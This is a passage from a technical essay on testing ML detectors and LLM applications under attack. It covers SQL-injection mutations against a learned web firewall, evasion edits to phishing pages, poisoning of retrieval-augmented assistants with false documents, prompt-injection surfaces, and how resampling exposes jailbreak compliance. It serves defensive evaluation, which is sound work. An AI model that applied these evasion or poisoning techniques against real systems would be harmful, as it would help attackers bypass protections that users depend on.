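Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints for a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes, which may be limited to adding code, not removing it. The altered object must still do its job, so a malicious database query must still run and have the same effect. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must survive any ordinary processing before the model, such as compressing a photo or deleting unused code. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so testers usually check that an altered program still does its job by running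 it and the original on a set of test cases.

Real changes also alter features that the attacker meant to leave alone. Adding a function call to a program may require importing a library, for example, and the detector may use that import as a feature. With these side-effect features *η*, the altered object *z′* has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

The side effects can help or hurt the attack, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful feature-space attack is necessary for a real one but not sufficient. No real input will fool the model unless some permitted change to the features does, and the tester still has to find an input that produces that change. The gap between feature-space and real attacks varies in size. *PAD*, a 2023 paper on Android malware, reports preliminary experiments in which side effects did not notably weaken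 attacks on one widely used set of features, but it gives no such result for other kinds of input.

### Why testers mutate the input

Feature extraction prevents a tester from tracing the model's gradient back to the input. A firewall rule that checks for a suspicious pattern outputs 1 or 0. Most small edits to the input leave that output unchanged and a few flip it, so the rule has no useful gradient. Testers can approximate the gradient of a rounding step in an image defence because the rounded image resembles the original. The same approximation fails here because a list of ones and zeros does not resemble a database query. The tester can still compute a gradient with respect to the features and learn, for example, that switching off rule 17 would lower the score. But that gradient does not show which characters to edit or whether the edit would trigger another rule.

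The usual alternative is mutation. The tester lists edits that should keep the input working, applies them more or less at random, runs each result through the whole chain of code and keeps the versions with lower scores. This black-box search finds only inputs that the listed edits can produce, so a poor list makes a weak model look robust.

Studies of three kinds of application show the importance of that list and of checking that an altered input still works. CORDIS includes all of these studies among TESTABLE's publications.

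### A web firewall that learns the weights of its rules

ModSecurity is an open-source web application firewall, a program that inspects requests before they reach a website. It uses OWASP's Core Rule Set, a collection of patterns typical of known attacks. Many of the rules target SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form that the site's database treats as part of a command in SQL, the usual language for database queries. Each rule has a severity from 2 to 5. ModSecurity adds up the severities of all matching rules and blocks the request if the total passes a threshold. Administrators can choose among four "paranoia levels", each of which adds rules to the previous one.

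Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, replace the fixed severities with weights learned from examples. Each rule becomes a feature φⱼ(z), which is 1 if rule *j* matches request *z* and 0 otherwise. The simplest of their models computes

score(z) = b + Σ wⱼφⱼ(z),

where the weights *wⱼ* and the constant *b* come from training. A rule that often matches harmless requests can get a weight of zero or even a negative one. Of the 60 SQL injection rules, 52 matched at least one training example and became features.

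Scano and colleagues tested the firewall on 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless requests, with the threshold set so that 1% of the harmless requests caused false alarms. Plain ModSecurity detected 92.5% of the attacks at the lowest paranoia level but only 68.6% at the highest, because the extra rules also matched harmless requests. The best learned model detected 99.5% with all the rules. The paper reports an improvement of more than 45%, but this is the relative increase over plain ModSecurity at the highest level. Over the lowest level, which is the default, the gain is about 7 percentage points. That is still a large improvement, since missed attacks fall from 375 to about 28.

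### Mutated attacks and adversarial training

Those tests used attacks not adapted to the firewall. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023), since revised to build on *ModSec-Learn*, added mutated attacks. The mutation tool, WAF-A-MoLE, makes seven kinds of edit to an SQL injection. It can change upper case to lower case, replace or add spacing, insert or rewrite comments, write a number in another notation, swap one operator for an equivalent, or add a condition that does not affect the result. It keeps edits that lower the firewall's score and may query the firewall up to 2,000 times per attack.

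Floris and colleagues then retrained the models on data that included mutated attacks and ran WAF-A-MoLE again from the start against each retrained model. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate on two datasets. The harmless queries in dataset 1 come from a generator, and those in dataset 2 are based on real traffic. The random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Firewall | Dataset 1: original attacks | Dataset 1: mutated attacks | Dataset 2: original attacks | Dataset 2: mutated attacks |
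|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity at its best level | 66.8% | 45.9% | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| Linear model | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| Linear model after adversarial training | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Linear model with limited weights | 82.6% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Limited weights and adversarial training | 84.2% | 81.8% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Random forest | 87.0% | 64.3% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
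| Random forest after adversarial training | 87.2% | 84.9% | 99.7% | 95.1% |

Adversarial training recovered most of the performance lost to the mutations and barely reduced performance on the original attacks. The 85% gain in robustness that the paper claims is a relative increase, from 45.9% to 84.9%, or 39 percentage points. Random guessing with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only 1% of attacks, so the paper is wrong to describe a detection rate below 50% as worse than random guessing.

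Results for the model with limited weights show how well reasoning in the feature space carries over to real queries. If an attacker could switch up to *λ* rules on or off at will, the score could fall by at most *λ* times the largest weight. Training can therefore penalise the largest weight instead of generating attacks. This method detected 98.3% of mutated attacks on dataset 2, but did worse than the ordinary linear model on dataset 1. The guarantee was a poor guide on dataset 1 because real edits switch rules in combinations that the attacker does not fully control.

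Part of the gain from adversarial training comes from side effects of WAF-A-MoLE's edits. The edits bypass more than a third of the rules and leave others unaffected, but they also trigger some rules that the original attack did not match. The retrained linear model relies more on the rules that the edits trigger or leave unaffected. This is a reasonable defense against WAF-A-MoLE, but the same tool produced both the training and the test attacks. A tool with different edits might not trigger those rules, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the model would detect mutations that WAF-A-MoLE cannot make.

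A tester here controls the text of the query and observes the firewall's score. The test needs one oracle to check whether the firewall caught the query, by comparing the score with the threshold, and another to check whether the query is still an attack. For the second, Floris and colleagues rely on the design of the edits rather than running each altered query on a database. Their example of a case change shows the risk, because it also alters the letters in the user name "admin". If the database treats "admin" and "ADmIn" as different names, as some do, an attack that needs to match that user could stop working, and the test would still count it as a successful evasion.

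Research on other detectors has the same weakness. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises existing attacks on detectors of hostile network traffic because nobody had tested whether the altered traffic was still malicious.

The firewall tests also call ModSecurity's engine directly from Python, without a web server or a website behind it, so they can't show whether a server would decode the request differently or whether a missed attack would do any harm. For example, if the marketplace's search form handles user input safely, the database treats an injected command as ordinary text.

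### Phishing pages that look the same to a visitor

A phishing page imitates a trusted site to steal passwords. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) attacks detectors that calculate 22 features from a page's HTML, the code that describes its content and layout. One feature depends on the share of elements, such as images and links, that point to other sites. The detectors treat a share below 15% as a sign of a harmless page, above 30% as a sign of phishing, and anything in between as suspicious. Because the feature has only these three values, it provides no useful gradient for a gradient-based attack, and the same is true of a firewall rule.

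The study uses 16 kinds of edit that should leave the page's appearance and behaviour unchanged. Some add elements that the browser does not display, and others rewrite existing code in an equivalent form. Eleven of them only need to be tried once. The other five add elements in batches and can be useful several times. With a budget of *Q* = 36 queries per page, this leaves

R = (Q − 11) / 5 = 5

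rounds in which the tool tries all five repeatable edits and keeps the best if it lowers the detector's confidence score.

Montaruli and colleagues tested six detectors, made from three learning algorithms and two sets of features, on 100 phishing pages. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detectors caught between 72% and 97% of the unaltered pages. After an attack that used about 30 queries per page, they caught none, although with only 100 pages, the true detection rate under attack could be as high as about 4%. Adding features from the web address improved detection of unaltered pages but did not help against the attack, which changed only the HTML.

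These detectors looked much stronger against an earlier set of attacks, which added hidden links without checking their effect on the score. The random forest with both sets of features still caught 90% to 96% of the pages. As another side effect, the added links made a page look more suspicious on some detectors. Links within a site lower the share of elements that point elsewhere, but a different feature counts them as suspicious.

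The search needs the detector's confidence score after every edit. A real browser or mail service may reveal only whether it blocked the page, which makes it harder to tell whether an edit helped. Montaruli and colleagues did not test detectors in commercial use.

The design of the edits again serves as the oracle for whether the page is still the same. Several edits use a script that restores the original content when the page loads, so the page is unchanged only in a browser that runs scripts. A detector that examined the page after loading would receive much of the original content. These edits might not evade it, in which case they would fail the constraint that changes must survive any processing before the page reaches the model. The drop to zero applies to detectors that read the HTML as it arrives.

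### Retrieved documents and the final answer

Suppose the marketplace adds an assistant that answers customers' questions from its help pages and from text that sellers write. Such assistants often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The application splits documents into short passages and stores a numerical description of each one. When a customer asks a question, the application finds the best-matching passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. A dishonest seller could add a page with a false refund policy to try to make the assistant repeat it.

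Most attacks of this kind aim to raise a false document's rank in the search results, and researchers had mostly tested them on the retrieval step alone. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) also measured the attacks' effect on the application's final answer. They compared retrieval with the whole application, but did not test the language model on its own.

The evaluation used 119 questions, each with a genuine document and a false one, plus 3,000 unrelated documents. Without the false documents, the application gave the expected answer to 75% of the questions. The table shows the average number of passages from the false document that reached the language model, and the share of answers that contained only the false claim. The tuned version combines settings that had seemed robust when changed one at a time, and retrieves 12 passages instead of 6.

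| Content of the false document | Default: false passages | Default: false answers | Tuned: false passages | Tuned: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim only, no optimisation | 1.9 | 19.3% | 3.2 | 21.0% |
| Added text similar in meaning to the question (ASC) | 2.0 | 18.5% | 3.5 | 16.8% |
| Added words chosen to raise the rank (PAT) | 2.1 | 24.4% | 3.5 | 22.7% |
| Added linking sentences (IDEM) | 2.5 | 37.0% | 3.8 | 30.3% |
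| Added copy of the question (Query+) | 2.6 | 38.7% | 3.9 | 31.9% |
| Whole document rewritten by a language model | not given | not given | 2.7 | 42.9% |

In the default version, attacks that got more passages through also tended to produce more false answers. In the tuned version, however, the rewritten document got the fewest passages into the prompt but produced the most false answers, presumably because the rewriting also made the false claim more prominent. A test that measured only retrieval would have ranked it last. Simply copying the question also beat two attacks that used gradients to choose their text.

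One cause of the gap is the code that splits documents into passages. Earlier attacks added text at the start of the document, where it may end up in a different passage from the false claim. The application can then retrieve the added text without the claim. Moving the text next to the claim raised the average share of false answers from 18.3% to 27.4%. This is an increase of about half, although De Stefano and colleagues write that the move typically doubled the share.

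The attack's success also depends on the contents of the database. In a smaller experiment with 20 questions, six unoptimised false documents succeeded about 60% of the time against one genuine document and about 45% of the time against four. The language model and retrieval method stayed the same, so testing either one alone could not have predicted the difference.

A tester running this experiment controls the documents and every setting and can observe the retrieved passages and the answer, whereas an attacker controls only the added documents. The oracle compares each answer with lists of acceptable true and false answers, including variants such as different date formats. It is fast, and it misclassified about 1% of the answers in the checks that De Stefano and colleagues report.

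An answer can also contain both the true and the false claim, and the tester has to decide whether to count this mixed answer as a successful attack. For the unoptimised document, tuning slightly increased purely false answers, from 19.3% to 21.0%, but cut mixed answers from 18.5% to 4.2%. Tuning therefore reduced the attack success rate only if mixed answers count, in which case the rate fell from 37.8% to 25.2%. For a refund policy, a mixed answer would probably mislead at least some customers, so the marketplace should count it.

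### Do component tests predict what the system does?

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) concludes that showing that a model is robust is not enough to show that the deployed system is robust, because failures also arise in data, preprocessing, other software and output controls. Practitioners who gave feedback on the work agreed. Recent experiments mostly support this conclusion, and they show that testing only the model can either overstate or understate the system's robustness.

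Misidentifying a file's type can weaken Gmail's malware check. The check first looks for known signatures, then uses file-type classifiers to send each attachment to a suitable scanner. One of these classifiers is Magika, an open-source neural network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. Gmail then sent the file to a scanner for the wrong type. Testing the scanners alone would not have revealed this weakness, because each might work perfectly on the files it was built for.

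The 90% is a success rate against Magika, though, not against Gmail. For the whole attack to work, a file must pass the signature check, go to the wrong scanner and escape that scanner as well:

P(evasion) = P(passes signatures) × P(misrouted | passes signatures) × P(missed | passes signatures and misrouted).

If every file passed the signature check, 90% were misrouted and the wrong scanners caught a third of those, the attack would succeed 60% of the time. Only the 90% is a real figure. Nasr and colleagues gave a proof of concept for evading the whole system, but took most of their measurements on Magika. They also developed a stronger version of Magika, which Google deployed in Gmail. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

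Multiplying success rates from separate tests is risky because the parts may fail on the same inputs. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured this for image classifiers combined with an attack detector. If a classifier has robust accuracy *R* and the detector catches a share *T* of attacks, then treating the two as independent gives a system accuracy of

R + (1 − R)T.

For a classifier with *R* = 55.9% and a detector with *T* = 73.0%, the estimate was 88.1% and the measured accuracy was 83.1%. For two weaker classifiers, the estimates were 3 and 6 points too low. These errors are modest, but they come from image models under one attack, so errors may be larger elsewhere.

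A full system can also catch an attack that gets past one of its components. Windows malware detectors commonly check signatures first, then use a fast static model that analyzes the program without running it, and finally a slow dynamic model that analyzes it as it runs. Suppose the static model clears files that score below 0.2, blocks those above 0.8 and passes the rest to the dynamic model. If an attacker lowers a malicious file's score from 0.9 to 0.4, this would be counted as an evasion in a test of the static model alone with a cut-off of 0.5. The full system would pass the file to the dynamic model, which may still catch it.

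Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a multi-stage detector and attacked it as a whole. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more effectively and also slowed it down, which detection rates don't measure. Early filtering saved computing time but weakened robustness, partly because files cleared by the static model never reach the dynamic model. The researchers attacked only the first two stages because no effective way to alter programs to evade the dynamic model was available, so their test left this last stage largely untested.

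Attacks developed on one model sometimes work on complete commercial products. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) altered a well-known piece of ransomware to fool a single decision-tree model, then uploaded it to a service that runs many antivirus products. The number of products that detected it fell from 59 to 40. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) reports that such samples generally do not transfer from one detector to another. The two results are compatible, since about two-thirds of the products that had detected the ransomware still did. An attack that succeeds against a component is worth trying on the full system, but the component test does not give the system's failure rate.

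In applications built on language models, even the ranking of models by robustness can depend on where a prompt injection enters. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared injections that entered an agent through a tool's output with ones that entered through the tool's description. Nearly half of the pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. The study covers only these two routes and one main family of injected instructions, but its results cast doubt on calling any model the "most robust" in general. If the marketplace's assistant reads seller pages, its developers should test injections in those pages, even if the model scored well in other tests.

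Testers should also record where each attack stops. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns robots, recommends separate success rates for accepting a malicious instruction, planning to follow it, generating the action and producing the physical result. The marketplace could similarly record how often a false seller page reaches the language model, how often the false policy appears in the answer, and how often the site issues a refund because of it.

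## Language models that answer the same prompt differently

The marketplace's assistant may repeat a dishonest seller's refund policy to one customer and not to the next, even if both ask the same question and the application retrieves the same passages. A tester who asks once sees only one of the possible answers.

Developers choose some of this variation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *zᵢ*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

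P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The software then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. *T* is the temperature, which the developer sets. Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request, the only possible first tokens are "Sorry" and "Sure", and "Sorry" scores 4 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the answer begins with "Sure" 1.8% of the time. At 0.5, this falls to about 0.03%. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so in theory the answer never varies.

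*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intentional nondeterminism, which comes from random sampling, from an unintentional kind, in which the model's token scores differ between identical requests. The company that runs the model may also replace or modify it without telling anyone. A tester needs to know which of these caused the answers to differ, because lowering the temperature removes only the intentional kind.

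### Rounding, batch size and server load

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced the unintentional variation to the way servers add numbers.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

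When a language model produces an answer, the order of addition normally doesn't depend on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and got results that were identical to the last bit. It found that the common explanation for the changing order, in which many cores work at once and each adds its result as it finishes, is incomplete.

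The order of addition depends on the size of the batch, the group of user requests that a server processes together to save time. With a large batch, each core can work through a complete sum from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to several cores and adds up the partial totals. This changes the order, and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user can neither control nor observe.

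The server is nondeterministic for a tester who controls only one of the simultaneous requests, even though repeating the whole set would give exactly the same answers.

The rounding differences are tiny and usually have no visible effect. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model selects, and every later token depends on that choice.

### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

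Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), at a temperature of zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

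The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, a property known as batch invariance. For example, the standard software might split a sum over 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 to use four cores, but the new version always uses pieces of 256, with a last piece of 232. After this change, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical.

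The mechanism behind the harmless difference in birthplace could also affect a safety test. If "Sorry" and "Sure" have nearly equal scores, whether the model refuses could depend on how many other people are using the server.

### The cost in speed

The first version of the fix was slow. Thinking Machines Lab timed a smaller model producing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 62% longer than the standard software.

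In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS reduced the average slowdown from deterministic inference to about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. It also added a seed to each request, a number that fixes the random draws so that a tester can repeat an answer exactly even at temperatures above zero. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

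The overhead has since fallen. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with batch-invariant calculations built in, and calls the overhead of one main step negligible. *LLM-42* (2026) avoids rewriting most of the calculations. The server generates tokens at normal speed, checks them with a fixed order of addition, and goes back if the results differ. *Detent* (November 2026) reports nearly standard speed by keeping the state of the batch from affecting which version of a calculation the server selects. But the feature is still in beta in vLLM, another widely used open-source server program, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*.

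Even with batch invariance, a model's answers can still differ between types of hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the rewritten calculations remain tied to one type of GPU. It cites earlier work in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and software set-ups, even at temperature zero. A marketplace engineer who records a failure on one machine may therefore not be able to reproduce it on another.

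### Models that change under the same name

Most developers use a language model through an API, which connects them to another company's servers. Fixing the seed and the temperature doesn't make a test repeatable if that company changes the model between runs.

To find out how often this happens, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 such connections from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These figures fluctuate because of batching, so a single difference proves nothing. The researchers therefore averaged each token's log probability over 24 readings, did the same for the next 24, and calculated the average gap between the two:

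S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|,

where *n* is the number of tokens and *āᵢ* is the average for token *i* in each window. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. That is 0.86 changes per connection per year, so a month-long test campaign would have about a 7% chance of a change partway through. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI and two other providers. No provider confirmed a specific change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also works only with providers that reveal log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, 23% of the connections that responded revealed them.

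*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the documentation of nine model developers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. The general name "deepseek-chat", for instance, covered ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety report. Such verification is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents.

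The marketplace should request a dated version of the model and record it with every test result. It would still have to trust the provider not to change that version. Repeating a small set of prompts every day would give the engineers some warning of a change, provided they first measure how much the results vary when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about safety tests in general, since two runs of an unchanged model may give different results.

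### Refusals that flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how seed and temperature affect whether models refuse harmful requests. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from its October 2026 revision. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A language model acting as a judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

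Larsen's stability index for a request is the share of its 20 answers that received the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / 20.

A request with 15 refusals, 4 partial answers and 1 full answer scores 0.75. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8, and 6.7% to 12% of requests did, depending on the model. The verdict on a request "flips" if the answers do not all receive the same label. The table shows the share of requests whose verdict flipped among the five answers at each temperature, and among all 20.

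| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The last column is higher partly because 20 answers offer more chances for disagreement than five. The figures also depend on how the tester treats partial answers. The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

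A model can have a high stability score and still be unsafe, because a request that it always obeys scores a perfect 1. Gemma was the most stable of the four models but refused least often.

Instability also varied a lot by subject. In the detailed results for Llama, 89% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular kind of harm. They may also be a poor guide to current commercial models, which are much larger than the ones Larsen tested.

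### Flips that came from the judge

At a temperature of zero, the five answers to each request should have been identical. Larsen found that they were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The likely cause is the rounding that Thinking Machines Lab described, since the server processed requests in batches without deterministic settings.

These identical answers also test the judge, since any difference in its labels for five copies of the same text must come from the judge rather than the model. Its labels differed for 1 of Llama's 643 sets of identical answers and 9 of Qwen 2.5's 154. The judge, which ran at a temperature of 1, therefore caused at least 9 of the 81 flips that Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero.

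The true number is probably higher. If the judge was as inconsistent on all 876 requests as on those 154, it would have produced about 51 flips even with a consistent model. Nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but more than half of the apparent instability at temperature zero could come from the judge. Testers can avoid much of this noise by running the judge at temperature zero and giving identical answers a single label.

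### How many runs a tester needs

Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, because the majority label among three answers matched the majority among all 20 about 95% of the time for Llama. Matching the majority is a reasonable target for learning how a model usually behaves, but it is the wrong target for a security test. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the majority label is "refuse", but an attacker can keep asking until the model complies.

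Suppose a prompt causes a failure in a share *p* of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1%, a single run misses the failure 99% of the time, and three runs miss it 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 runs. An attacker who can try 500 times succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

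| Failure rate per run | Chance that one run misses it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 500 tries succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 29 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 299 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 | 39% |

At the marketplace, an attack that rarely works can succeed without the attacker repeating it, because many customers ask the assistant similar questions. If a seller's page makes the assistant state a false refund policy in 1% of answers, and 500 customers ask about refunds, about five of them will be told the false policy.

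A tester has a harder task than an attacker, who needs only one prompt that works. Running each of Larsen's 876 requests 299 times would take 261,924 answers for a single model. A tester with a limited budget could run every prompt a few times and then rerun those that gave mixed results, but this will miss most prompts that fail 1% of the time.

If a prompt produces no failures in 299 runs, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, but not that the prompt is safe. If it produces three failures in 300 runs, the estimated failure rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%.

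The calculation also requires independent runs. Reusing the same seed on a deterministic server gives 299 copies of one answer. At temperature zero on an ordinary server, the answers vary only with the batch, so 299 requests sent during a quiet hour may be much more alike than 299 spread over a week.

Experiments with repeated prompts show that a single try can miss failures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) put 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times each, without any special wording, at a temperature of 0.8. An informal manual check found that about 42% of the requests succeeded at least once, though three automatic evaluators gave figures from 50% to 100%. In Larsen's study, the model fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. For half of those, an attacker would need two tries or fewer on average. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation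 Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the increase in observed failures came from the first few extra samples, so even a modest number of repeats is much better than none.

### An average failure rate can hide the risk

Suppose the marketplace tests its assistant with 100 different injected instructions, once each, and 10 succeed. Perhaps 10 of the instructions always work and the other 90 never do. Or perhaps all 100 work 10% of the time. Both would give about the same result in a single round of tests, but the risks are very different. The average chance that an attacker succeeds within *n* tries of one instruction is

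(1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

where *m* is the number of instructions and *pᵢ* is the failure rate for instruction *i*. With 50 tries, this is 10% in the first case and 99.5% in the second. Only repeated runs of the same instruction can distinguish the two.

Statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, draw a similar distinction for tests of ability in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), separating differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models scored about 83% on average on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or wrong, but they were more likely to answer the same fallacy question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

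### What deterministic inference does and doesn't buy

With deterministic inference, a tester can reproduce a failure that might never recur on an ordinary server. Suppose the engineers run the refund question with 299 seeds and the assistant states the false policy under seed 173. They can send the same prompt and seed again, get the same answer, and look for the step that went wrong.

They can't tell from that one seed how often customers will get the false policy. They need to test many seeds at the temperature the live assistant uses. If they set the temperature to zero for the test, every repeat gives the same answer. If that answer is correct, the test always passes, even though the live assistant may fail for one customer in a hundred.

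Checking a repair has a similar pitfall. Once the engineers edit the assistant's instructions, the model's scores change, and seed 173 no longer leads to the same answer. With a failure rate of 1%, the assistant would probably pass under seed 173 even if the edit had fixed nothing. To show that the repair worked, the engineers have to run a few hundred seeds again.

The marketplace could also run the live assistant deterministically at temperature zero. An attacker would then gain nothing by repeating the same prompt. But a small change in wording can change the answer, so the attacker could try 500 versions of the prompt instead. The engineers would have to test variations in wording, for which there is no equivalent of a list of seeds.

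### Guidance on repeated runs in 2026

NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026 as advice for outside testers. The document warns that answers vary even at temperature zero because of batching. It recommends running each test item several times, reporting confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty, and using worst-case statistics when the purpose is to assess risk. It also advises testers to record the model version, the provider and all settings, and to keep the full logs.

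NAAIMES doesn't specify a number of runs, so the tester has to balance precision against cost. More importantly for security, the guidance mainly covers tests of ability and excludes refusal tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Its general advice still applies to these tests, but the tester has to choose the number of runs based on what failure rate would matter and how many tries an attacker could make.

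Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft NIST guidance on automated tests, recommends making reliability a separate goal of evaluation. The marketplace's test report could do this by stating that the assistant gave the false refund policy in none of 299 answers, at its normal temperature and with different seeds, so the failure rate for that prompt is probably below 1%. The report should also give the model version and test dates, because the estimate may no longer hold after the provider's next update.

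## Testing language models for harmful output without an exact specification

The marketplace's engineers can count how often the assistant misstates the refund policy because they know the real one. They may also want to know whether a customer could get the assistant to produce harmful content, such as instructions for turning a replica pistol into a working one. They can again run each prompt hundreds of times, but they have no correct answer to compare the responses with, and two people may disagree about whether the same response is harmful.

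### What the image test has and the text test lacks

The table compares RobustBench's test for small photos with a test of whether a model "produces harmful content".

| | Altered photo | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The label differs from the correct one | The answer is "harmful", a word with no agreed definition |
| Allowed change | At most 8/255 per colour value | Any prompt of any length |
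| Metric | Share of photos that the classifier still labels correctly | Share of attempts that a person or program considers successful |

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the limit on the size of changes to an image has no counterpart for text. If an attacker replaces the cat in a photo with a dog, the classifier should change its answer, so the limit is there to keep the original label correct. A language model, however, should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original meaning to preserve and may write anything. Some limit would still be useful, because a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text can "succeed" without revealing a new weakness.

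Attack success rates can also be hard to interpret. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first could pick the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the second had only one. Because answers vary from run to run, the extra tries alone could explain much of the difference.

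Prompts used to test for harmful output may not clearly request it. One collection of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues consider one of its ten prompts about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly permitted. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe, although it might have violated the policy only once.

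### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In a paper presented at ICML 2026, Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks progressed slowly even for small changes to images, and that language models make the problem harder in three respects. One is that the problem is harder to define, because success and allowed changes have no definitions.

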